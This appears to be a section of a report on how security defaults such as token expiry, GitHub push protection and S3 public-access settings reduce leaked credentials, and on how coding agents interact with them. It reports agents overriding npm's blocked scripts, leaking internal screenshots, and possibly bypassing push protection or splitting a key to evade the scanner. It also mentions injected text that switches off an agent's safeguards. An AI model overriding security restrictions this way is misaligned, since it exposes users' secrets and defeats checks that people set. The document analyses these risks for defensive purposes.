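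An expiry date disables a leaked secret even if nobody notices the leak. If every secret from 2022 had lasted at most 90 days, none would have worked by April 2023. It is unclear how many break-ins this would have prevented, because that depends on how soon attackers use leaked secrets. GitHub warns that they typically do so within seconds, but the tokens that OpenAI's agents used in July may have leaked months before the agents found them. There seem to be no figures for how many attacks come soon after a leak and how many come much later.

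It is also unclear what people do when a service only suggests an expiry date. They can pick the longest period available, or write a script that puts each new token in the same exposed file.

The second Shai-Hulud attack gives a rough idea of what people choose when the safer token is optional. GitGuardian analysed secrets that the worm had collected from 6,943 machines. The secrets that still worked included 581 ordinary GitHub personal access tokens and only 104 fine-grained ones, a type GitHub had introduced three years earlier. This probably exaggerates people's preference for the older type, since tokens without an expiry date are more likely to still work when tested. Even so, offering a narrower token had not been enough to replace the broad one.

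### Push protection and the formats it misses

GitHub's push protection searches an upload for known types of secret before it becomes public, and refuses the upload if it finds one. The user can then remove the secret or bypass the block. Users could turn push protection on from August 2023, and GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) announced that it would be on by default for all uploads to public repositories.

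The change is unusually easy to study because push protection covers only some types of secret. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) reports that leaks of OpenAI keys and certain GitHub keys fell sharply after the default changed. Leaks of passwords for MySQL and MongoDB, two common databases, did not fall noticeably, and leaks of Google API keys rose. If the drop were due to developers becoming more careful, all of these leaks should have fallen.

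Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a much larger collection. The company searched an August 2025 copy of 224 million public repositories and tested the secrets in July 2026. The company found that push protection had roughly halved the rate at which the secret types it recognises reached public code.

Both companies sell scanning tools that compete with GitHub's. They gain by showing that GitHub's protection is incomplete, so their agreement that it works where it applies is fairly convincing.

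Of the 543,699 secrets that still worked, 51.8 per cent were of types that push protection does not block by default. If half of all leaks are of types it does block, and the default halves those leaks, the total falls by only a quarter. Truffle Security also found 199,843 working secrets in files last changed after the default took effect.

Some gaps are hard to close. Many Google API keys start with the same characters, whether they are meant for a public web page or give access to a paid AI model. A rule that blocked all of them would stop many harmless uploads, and users would probably learn to bypass it. GitHub is still adding other types of secret, according to its *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026).

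Truffle Security reports that working secrets per million files rose from 9.5 for files last changed in 2022 to 11.6 for those last changed in 2025. The company counted only secrets that still worked in July 2026. By then, owners had had four years to cancel secrets from 2022 but only about one year to cancel those from 2025. Some of the rise would therefore have appeared even if people had leaked secrets at a constant rate, so it doesn't show that the default failed.

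GitHub adds that push protection has blocked "millions of secrets". The number of leaks it prevented is lower, because some developers would have noticed the secret themselves and others bypassed the block. None of these sources measures whether fewer leaks led to fewer break-ins. A reduction in break-ins seems likely, but it could be small if attackers have plenty of other secrets to use.

### Defaults without a before-and-after study

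There seems to be no published study of whether PyPI's 2FA requirement reduced account takeovers. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026) describes the daily checks for expired email domains that PyPI added in 2025, the year after the requirement took effect. A simple before-and-after comparison could not easily separate the effects of the requirement, the domain checks and trusted publishing.

Cloud storage is a more surprising gap, since companies have exposed private files through it for years. Amazon's S3 service stores files in containers called buckets. According to AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022), Amazon had blocked public access by default since 2018 for buckets that people created on its website. It extended that default to buckets created by programs or from the command line only in April 2023. Existing buckets kept their settings.

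For more than four years, then, a person using the website got a safer default than a program did. An agent would normally have used the command line and got the weaker default. A service that changes a default should therefore apply the change to every way of creating the same thing.

There appear to be no public figures on how many buckets were exposed before and after the change. Amazon could produce them quite easily by counting publicly readable buckets by creation date. A sudden drop in April 2023 among buckets created by programs, with no similar drop among those created on the website, would be strong evidence that the default worked.

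There is no before-and-after evidence for npm 12 either, and good evidence is unlikely without usage figures.

### Agents change settings for different reasons

People often keep a default because changing it seems pointless or risky. Most participants interviewed for *Users' Activity Logs* (2026) had left their privacy settings alone. One thought changing them would make no difference, and another feared breaking a working email account. The interviews concerned Google's activity records rather than developer tools, but these motives are probably common.

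An agent has no such reluctance. It may still keep a default, because the ordinary command is usually the shortest way to do the task. But when a default blocks the task, a person may give up or ask a colleague, while an agent may override the restriction, as Ana's did with npm's blocked scripts.

Defaults that do not interrupt the task should therefore carry over fairly well to agents. If Ana's agent needs a token for an afternoon, it has no reason to reject one that expires in a week. Push protection is less certain to carry over, because it stops the upload and offers a way to bypass the block. An agent told to publish the help-desk program might remove the key from the file, as GitHub intends, but it might also bypass the block or split the key into two pieces that the scanner no longer recognises.

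*AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub* (Ticong, 2026) describes how coding agents exposed private images by using public workarounds to share screenshots. The security company Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations, including billing records, according to *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026). The problem is widespread, but its rate is unknown because nobody knows how many screenshots agents shared safely.

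Human inertia still matters when an agent does the work, because the agent's own settings have defaults too. When Claude Code requests permission to run a new command, the user can choose to always allow it. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that Claude Code then saves the exact command in a settings file in the project's folder. If the command contains a password, so does the file, and the user may later publish that file with the rest of the project.

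TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that a search of about 46,500 npm packages found Claude Code's settings file in 428 of them. About one in thirteen of those files contained working credentials. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports the same problem on GitHub, where the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 public repositories. Storing the file outside the project folder, or leaving it out of uploads by default, would protect users who never think about the risk.

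Instructions can also act as defaults. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP settings files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 worked, and blames setup guides that tell users to put keys directly in those files. An analysis cited in *Agent Authenticator* (2026) found that 53 per cent of 5,205 open-source MCP servers rely on permanent keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5 per cent use OAuth. An agent setting up a tool will probably follow the guide more faithfully than a person would, so correcting the guide's example could improve security with unusually little effort.

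Scanners may also miss some of the credentials that agents expose. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) studied skills, which are reusable instructions for agents. Credentials can leak through a skill's plain-language text or through output that the model reads, and existing detectors cover neither route.

A default offers little protection if the agent can change it with the access it already has. *Agent Authenticator* makes the related point that malicious text that takes over an agent can also switch off safeguards running inside the agent's own process. GitHub could let an agent remove a secret by itself but require a person's 2FA to bypass the block. GitHub would then ask the person only when the agent requested an exception, and the rule would hold even if the agent kept trying to finish its task.

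Nobody seems to have measured how often agents override security defaults, although this would be much easier to test than human behaviour. A researcher could give the same agent hundreds of identical tasks, randomly assign each run to one of two defaults, and count the finished tasks and exposed secrets. If secrets leaked in 10 per cent of runs under one default and 5 per cent under the other, about 430 runs with each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The test would not show how often the situation arises in ordinary work, but GitHub could help with that by publishing how often push protection stops its own Copilot agent and what the agent does next.
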